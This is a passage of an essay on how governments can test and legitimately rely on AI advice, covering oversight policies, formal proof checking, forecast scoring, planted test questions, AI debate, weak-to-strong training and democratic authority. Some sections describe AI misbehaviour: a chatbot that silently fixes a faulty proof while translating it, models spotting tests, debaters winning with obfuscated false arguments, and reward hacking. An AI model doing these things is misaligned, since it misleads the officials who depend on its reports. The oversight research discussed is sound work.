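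Agencies may also argue that prompts are private. American courts often let an agency withhold its internal deliberations, so that staff can give frank advice without fear. A chatbot's answers might be protected if the chatbot is like a colleague an official discusses an idea with, but the agency should have to disclose them if the chatbot is like the lorry drivers' crash-risk model. The second comparison fits better when an official uses the answers to sort cases. The reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers, though the official's own questions may reveal what they were thinking.

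In 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. The answers were harmless, but their release showed that a minister's chatbot history can be a public record.

The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That may be too short, since a lawsuit can easily start later. The log should also identify the model version and any documents the model retrieved. Without these details, nobody can reconstruct the advice by asking the question again, because the company may have replaced the model.

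### Should an agency have to justify the tool first?

Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the policies assumed people can reliably oversee algorithms, though there is little evidence that they can.

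Green's second objection was that these rules legitimize faulty tools. An agency could never defend a secret, unvalidated risk score as the sole basis for a sentence, but it can defend the score as one factor that a judge may overrule. The court in *Loomis* reasoned in almost exactly this way. If the score misleads the judge, the judge takes the blame, while the agency that bought the tool and the company that sold it can point to the warnings.

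Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval. Canada has had a milder version since 2019. Its federal departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before they automate a decision, and a person must make the final choice in the decisions with the greatest impact. But departments score their own assessments and don't need public approval.

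One reply is that human reviewers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for a person, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility, slowing a process down, or treating somebody with dignity. A man who has lost his benefits may be better off explaining himself to a caseworker even if the caseworker seldom changes the result. The paper agrees with Green that a law that simply adds a person is likely to fail, and argues that the law should specify the person's role. Green's proposal is compatible with this, as long as an agency that wants a caseworker for the sake of dignity doesn't present the caseworker as a safeguard against error.

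Allegheny County is a partial counterexample to Green's first objection, since its hotline staff corrected many faulty scores. The case also supports the proposal, because if the county had been required to produce evidence, it would have learned that its reviewers needed access to each family's records.

It is harder to decide who should judge the agency's evidence. Green's proposal improves matters by moving the question from a caseworker with five minutes to a legislature with several months, but the legislators may not be able to tell a good validation study from a bad one either. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested treating human overseers as fallible too, and checking them with measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and review by others. Such review helps if the second group of overseers can see something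 the first could not.

Approval before adoption also suits a tool with one purpose, such as COMPAS, better than a chatbot. A department can test whether a system predicts reoffending well enough, but it can't test every question its staff might ask ChatGPT. A workable rule might approve the chatbot for general use but require a separate justification before anyone uses it to sort people, grants or targets. Under that rule, Fox would have had to define DEI in writing and show that ChatGPT's answers matched the definition on a sample of grants. McDonald's staff could have marked such a sample in an afternoon. But Fox and Cavanaugh had already ignored the agency's chairman and the statute that put him in charge, so they might well have ignored this rule too.

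## How can someone who knows less test an adviser who knows more?

McDonald's staff could have tested ChatGPT on a sample of grants because they knew which grants concerned diversity. Officials who don't know the right answers need other ways to test an adviser. Some methods require very little of the official but work for only a few kinds of question, while others work for almost any question but require a harder judgment.

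### Advice that comes with a proof

A clerk who knows nothing about prime numbers can use the proof-checking program Lean to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for certifying that proof:

1. *The statement is right.* Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
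2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Two separate programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the library's wording and found that they matched.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checking programs accepted it. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) also reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, a proof could assume what it was supposed to prove.

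In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman described believing a result because the checking program Lean accepted it as "basically an appeal to authority". This is true, but the authority is a program that anybody can test, not the AI system that wrote the proof. Checking programs do have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reported that the number found rose sharply in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked.

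Formal proofs used to take too much human work for most government uses. Hales noted that formalising a proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work, whereas Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. Checking such a proof takes little expertise but can require a powerful computer. The mathematician who runs the Xena blog ran out of memory while checking the Fermat proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

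A valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a third cube, and likewise for higher powers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles this statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In the earlier railway example, if the definition of a train left out maintenance trolleys, a trolley could hit a train even if the proof were correct.

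Reading the statement can itself take an expert. One AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, but the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

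The Navier–Stokes problem shows that the official wording of a question may not match what people wanted to ask. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the prize rules allowed an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's model found a proof that used a contrived force unlike anything in nature. Most experts had wanted to know what happens without any such force, and three mathematicians soon showed that OpenAI's method could not answer that question. Tao reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the version without the force in November, with heavy use of AI. Experts had noticed the gap in September because they knew why the question mattered, which they could not have learned from a proof checker.

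Officials will also want an explanation in ordinary language, which the checker doesn't verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement with a faulty written proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot fixed the mistake without saying so, so Lean accepted the code while the written proof remained wrong. The paper also reports places where OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof claims stronger bounds than its Lean code establishes. This doesn't make the written proof wrong, but the Lean code is not evidence that it is right. If an AI system sends a ministry a formal proof and a ten-page summary, the checker has verified only the formal theorem.

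### Keeping score

Most advice comes without proof, but some of it can be checked against later events. Goldman's argument for trusting track records depends on someone scoring them fairly, which is harder when advisers give probabilities. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a scoring rule that is still in common use. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

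Suppose two advisers forecast whether a river will flood in each of four weeks.

| Week | Did it flood? | Adviser A's forecast | A's score | Adviser B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 4 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.225 | | 0.21 |

A was far ahead after three weeks but fell behind B after one confident mistake. The rule also penalises exaggeration. An adviser who believes the chance of a flood is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90 per cent.

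A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. If a river floods in 2 per cent of weeks, somebody who forecasts a 2 per cent chance of flooding every week will get a good score, about 0.02, without knowing anything about this week's weather. Officials should therefore compare an adviser with a simple rule like this one as well as with other advisers.

Four weeks are also far too few to judge anybody. Suppose a ministry wants to replace an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time with one that is really right 90 per cent of the time. It will accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The number of resolved cases it needs is

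[(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 107.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates the ministry chose. If the ministry doesn't already know the old adviser's accuracy and has to test both advisers on separate questions, it needs about 200 cases for each. With only ten cases, an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will get at least nine right about 74 per cent of the time. The worse adviser will do so about 38 per cent of the time, so a score of nine or more is only mild evidence that an adviser is the better one.

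Proving that serious failures are very rare takes far more cases. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 uses without failing, so a regulator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the regulator needs about 47,000 in total.

Tax offices and benefits agencies can collect thousands of similar cases, and weather services do so every week. A foreign ministry might get 20 comparable forecasts a year, so it would need more than five years to reach 107 forecasts, and the developer would replace the model long before then. Officials can't score a recommendation without knowing what the alternative would have led to. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that simulations of rival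 policies have the same problem.

### Planting questions with known answers

Officials can get results sooner by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. If an AI adviser gets 5 per cent of such questions wrong, officials who ask 60 of them have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake.

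An official can test an adviser who knows more overall by asking about something that only the official knows. A water agency could install river gauges, keep the readings private for a year, and ask the AI system to estimate them from the rainfall. A clerk could then compare the estimates with the readings without understanding hydrology.

Besides planting questions, officials can also plant mistakes for an adviser to find, which software engineers call *error seeding*. Suppose a treasury adds 20 deliberate errors to a long budget document and asks an AI system to find all the errors. The system finds 15 of the planted errors and 30 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the system has found about three-quarters of them, so the document had about 40 real errors and about ten remain. But people tend to plant errors they can think of, such as sums that don't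 add up. A false assumption that nobody in the treasury has questioned is probably harder to find, so more than ten may remain.

The same method can test human reviewers, which would supply the evidence Green wanted agencies to produce. An agency could slip wrong recommendations into its caseworkers' queue, count how many they reject, and withdraw the rest before they affect anybody.

Planted questions reveal little if the adviser can tell they are tests, and leading models often can. The best protection is to take the questions from real work and send them through the usual channel. Even then, officials can plant only questions that somebody can answer, so a system that passes every one may still fail on the questions where the ministry most needs its advice.

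### Comparing independent systems

The checks on the Riemann proof are a good example of using several systems. Breitner explained that the checkers exist because a bug in one will, with luck, not be in the others. A public comparison now includes 36 checkers, some written by independent programmers in different programming languages. They all receive exactly the same question, so if one rejects a proof that the others accept, either it or the others must have a fault, and programmers can look for the step where they differ.

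The people running these checks were less independent than the checkers. Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, a version of the AI that had found the proof, and so did Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein published the scripts, so anybody can repeat the checks without Claude. The reliance on Claude would be alarming if the only evidence were Claude's report that the checks had passed.

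A ministry that can't compare forecasts this precisely can still ask two systems the same question separately and investigate whenever they disagree. Suppose each system gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 18 per cent of the time, and by checking those cases the ministry will catch 90 per cent of the first system's mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.39, the average Kohli measured, it will catch only about 55 per cent.

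Checking an AI's advice against a second system is less useful if both tend to make the same mistakes, so the choice of second system matters. A forecast based on old flood records may be less accurate than a leading AI model's forecast, but it is less likely to share the AI's mistakes. When the two systems disagree, somebody still has to find out which is right, and the official may not be able to.

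### Letting two systems argue

In 2018, *AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to work through the whole question if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one point. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

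Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In the 2018 paper, a judge that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 89 per cent when two debaters chose them. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found much weaker effects when the judge could see everything. An official who can read every word of a forecast but can't judge it is closer to the judge in Kenton's study.

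Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief. They chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which might be the false one, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

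The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that the debate group had only about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That group also started with a lower score than the people with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve.

The study's other results may be more useful to a committee. People who read debates and rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all debate readers. Groups whose members' votes counted in proportion to their confidence improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent accuracy. Discussion afterwards added nothing, so a committee may lose little by voting straight after the debate.

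AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A ministry that used a small model as the judge to save money could get less accurate judgments than it would without a debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offered an explanation for such mixed results. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

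The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after receiving the critique. Elasky and colleagues treated this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It suggests that officials should ask a critic for specific claims they can check, such as "the estimate omits the pumping station on page 40", rather than general ones such as "the cost estimate seems optimistic".

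Most of the benefit came from the critic's first response, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Extra rounds may matter more when debate is part of a model's training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an additional rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but reduced those of two stronger judges by 2.8 and 3.7 per cent. An agency would therefore need to know how good its judges are to choose the better format.

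Debate can fail even if the critic is honest and knows the advice is wrong. Suppose an economic forecast rests on 1,000 steps and one is false. The critic may have good evidence against the conclusion but be unable to find the false step. The judge must then weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. Researchers call arguments with such hidden flaws *obfuscated arguments*. They have designed forms of debate meant to prevent these arguments from winning, but the designs work only under certain assumptions. Models trained to win debates may also learn which false arguments a particular judge tends to believe.

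### Training a strong model under a weak supervisor

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters can't judge the answers, some ratings will be wrong, and the model might learn to repeat the raters' mistakes. Or the model might do better than the raters, because it has already learned a lot about the subject elsewhere and the ratings only show it what people want.

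In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model in place of the human raters. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure. They first trained the small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. Then they trained a large model on these flawed labels, and a second copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. They measured the share of the gap that the large model closed:

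(large model with flawed labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model).

If the small model is right 60 per cent of the time and the large model would be right 90 per cent of the time with correct labels, a large model that reaches 75 per cent with the small model's flawed labels has closed half the gap. In the best-known result, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers had also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels.

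Later research found limits. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed, the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisors. Combining several supervisors and learning which to trust improved results on changed data by over 30 per cent compared with other methods. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the strong model improves at first, then levels off at a limit set by its supervisor's bias.

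The type of mistake in a model's training labels matters as much as the number. Suppose inspectors label photographs of river embankments as safe or unsafe, and they mislabel 20 per cent at random. A model can still learn what an unsafe bank looks like, because only the correct labels follow a pattern. But if the inspectors always label cracked clay banks as safe, the model will probably learn that cracked clay is safe.

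An official also can't repeat the last step of the experiment, which was to calculate how much of the gap the model had closed. Burns and colleagues could do this because they knew the correct answers. A ministry that had the correct answers to its own questions would use them to train the model. Without them, it has to rely on track records, planted questions and critics to find out whether the training worked.

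### Should the ministry build the flood barrier?

Most advice mixes claims that need different tests. Suppose an AI system recommends a £40 million flood barrier for a river town. The ministry has no hydrologists, but it can divide the recommendation into parts.

| Part of the advice | How the ministry can test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The software always orders the gates to close when the gauge reads above 4 metres | Formal proof | Whether the gauge is accurate and the gates move |
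| The gates will fail less than once in 10,000 closures | Trials | Almost everything, at one trial a week |
| The model predicts ordinary river levels well | Scores against readings the model has not seen | Whether it also predicts extreme floods |
| The barrier will send little water towards a village downstream | A critic, a separate flood model and a survey of the ground | Mistakes in rainfall data that both models use |
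| A severe flood has a 1 per cent chance each year | Comparison of several methods | Most of it, because the climate is changing and severe floods are rare |
| The village should accept a higher risk for the town's sake | None | A choice between people's interests |

Trials of the gates would take about 577 years at one a week, so the ministry would have to test the motors and seals separately and rely on engineers to combine the results. The claim about the village is better suited to debate, because if a critic objects that the flood model uses the wrong height for a road embankment, a surveyor can measure it the same afternoon.

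The recommendation depends most on the chance of a severe flood. If such a flood would cause £200 million of damage and the barrier would prevent all of it, a 1 per cent chance each year makes the barrier worth £2 million a year on average. Over 100 years, with future benefits discounted at 3.5 per cent a year, this comes to about £55 million, so the barrier is worth building. If the chance is really 0.5 per cent, the barrier is worth only about £28 million, and the ministry should spend the money on something else.

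No track record can settle this, because telling a yearly chance of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent, by the standards of the earlier test, would take nearly 2,000 years of records from an unchanging river. Fifty years of records have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no flood as rare as one in 100 years. But the ministry only needs to know whether the yearly chance is above about 0.72 per cent, or one in 140, because above that level the barrier pays for itself. Officials can put that question to the AI system, a separate flood model and a human hydrologist. If all three put the chance near 2 per cent, their disagreements about the exact number don't matter. If their estimates range from 0.4 to 1.5 per cent, the ministry has learned that the recommendation is close to a guess.

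The discount rate partly expresses how much the government cares about people who will live in the town decades from now, although it looks like another technical figure. The same barrier is worth about £103 million at 1.5 per cent and about £33 million at 6 per cent, which is less than it costs. An AI system can calculate all three figures correctly, and a clerk can confirm them with a spreadsheet, but neither can show which rate is right.

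Luo and colleagues warned that simulations can make questions of value like this look technical, and move authority from accountable politicians to the people who build the models. They also argued that the people a simulation describes should help to design and validate it. Villagers may know that a lane floods before the river gauge shows any rise, a fact that neither flood model would include. They may also object to the barrier. If it adds £100,000 a year to the village's expected flood damage, the whole scheme still has a net benefit of about £12 million at a 3.5 per cent discount rate. In that calculation, a pound of damage has the same weight wherever it falls, and the villagers may reasonably reply that nobody consulted them about this weighting.

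## Should an elected government follow advice better than its own judgment?

Suppose a ministry has scored its AI system's advice on flood defences for years and found it better on average than its officials' judgment. But voters elected the minister, not the system. The minister has to decide whether to follow the advice routinely, and parliament has to decide whether the law should ever require this.

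### The cost of ignoring good advice

People can get hurt when officials ignore good advice. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) gives bail as an area where algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm choosing which defendants to hold in jail before trial. They estimated that it could reduce missed court appearances by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Some judges may have had aims that the simulation left out, such as letting a parent go home to their children. Still, giving up even a small part of that improvement would be a significant loss.

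When a minister rejects advice that would have worked, usually nobody finds out, whereas following advice that fails may lead to an inquiry. This gives ministers a reason to reject good advice even if they feel no algorithm aversion.

Testing a system before using it also delays its benefits. Suppose a system for dispatching ambulances has a 90 per cent chance of saving 100 lives a year, and a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause 300 extra deaths a year. Only a one-year trial, during which nobody acts on the system's advice, would reveal the fault. Adopting the system at once saves 60 lives a year on average. Holding the trial first saves none in the first year and 90 a year on average after that, because the service drops the system if it is faulty. The trial therefore saves more lives only if the service would keep the system for more than three years, including the trial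 year. If the developer replaces the model every year, a service that gives each version a year's trial will never use any of them.

Advocates of faster adoption also worry about governments falling behind the firms they regulate. If companies use AI to draft their filings, find gaps in the rules and lobby legislators, an agency that does everything by hand may no longer understand what those companies are doing. An agency that holds back now may also have to adopt AI in a hurry during a later crisis, with untrained staff and no time for tests. One proposed remedy is to prepare tools outside government in advance. Sceptics reply that officials would still have to approve, buy and learn to use these tools during the crisis.

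This is a good argument for using AI but a much weaker one for deferring to it. An agency can have an AI system search a company's filing for contradictions and then check each one itself, gaining most of the speed while still relying mostly on its own judgment. If the agency buys its AI system from the company it regulates, faster adoption could also increase that company's influence.

### Why knowing more does not make someone the boss

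In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known argument against treating expertise as a source of authority. He called it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people have authority over others because they know better. A patient usually does well to take a doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate comes from the patient's consent. Most people have never agreed to be governed, so a government's authority needs some other basis.

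Estlund proposed that political power needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, which exclude those of people who are, for example, crazy or vicious. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, this would not justify coercing atheists based on Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it. Many citizens could also reasonably doubt an AI system's judgment about what is just, even if that judgment were excellent.

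Estlund argued that democratic laws bind people partly because the process that makes them tends to do better than chance. He did not think fairness alone was enough, since flipping a coin is also fair. Similarly, a jury's verdict has moral force partly because evidence and cross-examination make it more likely to be right. Better advice can therefore strengthen a democratic decision. But if a jury skipped the evidence and copied a chatbot's verdict, the defendant's duty to accept that verdict would be much less clear.

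When Estlund made this argument in an online exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for having power than "because there are more of us". Caplan pointed out in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities give orders too. A panel of economists that blocked a tariff would mainly be stopping the majority from bossing consumers around. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan is right that a majority can be both ignorant and bossy, but that may be a reason to limit what any government can do to people rather than to put economists in charge.

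None of this forbids a minister to follow an AI system's advice. The minister's decision has authority because of the minister's office, regardless of where the advice came from. Estlund's objection applies when officials tell people to obey because the system is more likely to be right.

### Guardians, masters and blind deference

The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised rule by "guardians", an elite with superior knowledge and virtue. In *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) chose nuclear weapons as the test case because few subjects seem to need experts more. He described a choice between two strategies. The first is more likely to prevent a nuclear war, but a war would kill almost everybody in the United States. The second makes war more likely, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population.

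If the first strategy carries a 1 per cent risk of war and the second a 4 per cent risk, the expected number of deaths is the same. A physicist can help to estimate these risks, but expertise in physics cannot show which risk a country should take.

Dahl also doubted the experts' technical judgment. He cited the United States' decision to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. Critics using little more than common sense had predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. Dahl suggested that anyone who claimed to have the knowledge to rule should propose policies in a dozen fields and let specialists in each examine them. He expected every claimant to fail. A leading AI model of late 2026 might do rather well on this test, so this part of the case against guardians looks weaker than it did in 1985.

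Dahl's argument about power has held up better. He argued that a people who hand their authority to guardians can recover it only by revolution. A government can cancel its contract with an AI company much more easily. But if its own staff can no longer do the work, it may be unable to use the authority it still legally holds.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to a perfectly benevolent adviser if its power were uncontrolled. As Rost summarises Pettit's view, people are unfree if anyone is able to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. For example, a servant with a kind master is still unfree if the master could turn cruel and the servant could do nothing about it. A ministry that always followed one company's model would give that company a similar power over benefit claimants, since the company could change the model's advice without the claimants' knowledge.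 Claimants would need a way to contest decisions even if the company never abused its position.

Following an adviser is not always a loss of self-government, however. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher of democracy, distinguished three kinds of blind deference, which are easy to confuse:

- *Informationally blind*: the person knows nothing about the subject.
- *Reflectively blind*: the person has no reason at all to choose this adviser.
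- *Politically blind*: the person has no reason to expect decisions that fit their own interests, values and aims.

Lafont objects mainly to politically blind deference. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont (2020) accepts that experts may set interest rates if the central bank pursues goals that citizens have chosen, since even a voter who knows nothing about monetary policy can then share in self-government. But if a government legalises the gene editing of embryos only because a reliable adviser recommends it, citizens can't tell which of their other beliefs they would have to revise to agree. The adviser might think that gene editing is harmless, or that it saves enough lives to justify the harm.

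A right to dismiss the adviser doesn't solve this problem. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) compares this arrangement to authorising a dictator, which does not become democratic just because the people may change their minds later.

Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, argues that Lafont's ideal demands a lot of ordinary citizens and overlooks the benefits of deferring to people who know more. *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* makes the related objection that deference to technical experts isn't blind, since one can give reasons for it. Those reasons show that the deference isn't reflectively blind, but it may still be politically blind, because even an excellent flood model gives the minister no reason to expect that its recommendation balances the town against the village as voters would want.

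### Can officials tell whether following the advice helps?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that favors experts much more. In Rost's summary, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives an example that fits this test. A passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the treatment tells someone else what to do. That person already had a duty to help, so they ought to follow the doctor's instructions. Similarly, a minister with a duty to protect a river town would be wrong to reject better advice just to assert their authority.

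Rost points out that Raz limits his test to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves, even if they don't understand its reasoning. A minister who can't judge an adviser's performance therefore can't rely on the test. Judging performance means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This becomes harder if the adviser changes the world it advises on, or can predict how officials will measure its success. If a system advises the police to close stations where people report crimes, recorded crime may fall even if the streets are no safer. Officials would need a better measure, and the system might be better than they are at identifying each measure's weaknesses.

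Viehoff adds that obeying an expert can make up for people's poor judgment only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the matter. Suppose an official is right 70 per cent of the time without help, and one of several advisers is right 95 per cent of the time. If the other advisers are never right, the official must pick the good one about 74 per cent of the time to do better by following advice. If the others are right half the time, picking the good one 45 per cent of the time is enough. Viehoff's condition may therefore be too strict where even the weaker advisers are fairly good.

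Moral advice is much harder to evaluate than technical advice. People who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, but they can judge a moral adviser only by their own moral views. Viehoff concludes that citizens who disagree about morality will trust different experts, so no single expert can claim authority over them all. Authority is easier to establish on technical questions. If citizens have democratically accepted a duty to limit infections, for example, the government's chief scientist may have authority over how to do it.

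### What central banks show

Central banks divide the work this way. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target, which has been 2 per cent since 2003, and a nine-member committee at the Bank of England decides the interest rate. The committee publishes its votes and minutes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in a public letter. When inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, anyone could see that the Bank had missed its target without understanding its forecasting models. But it took economists to estimate how much of the overshoot was the Bank's fault and how much was due to energy prices after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

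The bank's example is awkward for anyone who thinks unelected experts should never make binding decisions. But it doesn't refute Estlund, because the committee's power comes from an Act of Parliament. A cleverer economist at a university who disagrees with the committee has no power to change interest rates.

The bank is independent partly because its experts know more, and partly because elected politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. An AI adviser could help ministers resist similar temptations, provided its developer isn't tempted to skew the advice. The bank's decisions are also only partly technical. Bringing inflation down faster may put more people out of work, so a mandate that doesn't specify the speed leaves the experts to choose between people's interests.

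According to Rost, the former central banker Paul Tucker thinks such delegation is legitimate only if it comes with clear but limited mandates, transparency and explicit constraints. An AI adviser could meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | Bank of England | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Published mandate | An Act of Parliament and a government target | Possible, if the government also publishes the system's instructions |
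| Reasons | Minutes, votes and public letters | Partly: the system can write reasons, but they may not explain what produced the advice |
| Visible results | Monthly inflation figures | Only on subjects where results become known |
| Terms of office | Fixed terms for committee members | Partly: approval of one model version can expire, but a system has no career to lose |
| Power to change the arrangement | Parliament can amend the Act | Yes in law, but in practice only if people or another system can do the work |

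The last condition can be weak for central banks too. The European Central Bank's basic mandate is set by a treaty that EU member states can change only unanimously. A parliament that lets an AI system make decisions should therefore keep the power to end the arrangement by an ordinary vote.

### Treating an AI system like an agency

Caputo proposed applying the lessons of administrative law to AI systems that help to govern AI, and drew four rules from the way legislatures and courts control expert agencies:

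1. *Limit the task.* Lawmakers should give the system a clear principle to follow, and people should keep the most serious choices or closely supervise them.
2. *Demand reasons.* The system should follow a set process and give its true reasons, not a justification it produces afterwards.
3. *Let the public take part.* The system should have to consider people's comments and respond to them.
4. *Use real expertise.* Overseers should not interfere so much that they lose the benefit of delegating.

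For example, an AI system might propose how capable a model must be before its developer has to run a full safety evaluation. An accountable person could then accept or reject that threshold. A system might also decide where to send a limited number of safety testers, with a person approving any large reassignment.

The first rule needs to be stricter for AI than it has been for agencies. American courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle", but the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. Courts have accepted vague phrases such as "the public interest". Officials interpret such phrases using precedents, colleagues and a sense of what would cause outrage. ChatGPT had much less context when Fox asked whether humanities grants related "at all" to DEI, and it marked a history of the plastics industry as related.

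Caputo suggested that tools for examining a model's internal workings, or monitoring its written reasoning, might eventually reveal its true reasons more reliably than courts can learn those of human agencies. That would be an advantage, since nobody can look inside an official's head. But courts can question officials and read their emails, and a ministry would need experts to tell whether the new tools had found the model's true reasons. Caputo called the proposal preliminary and left the detailed rules for later work.

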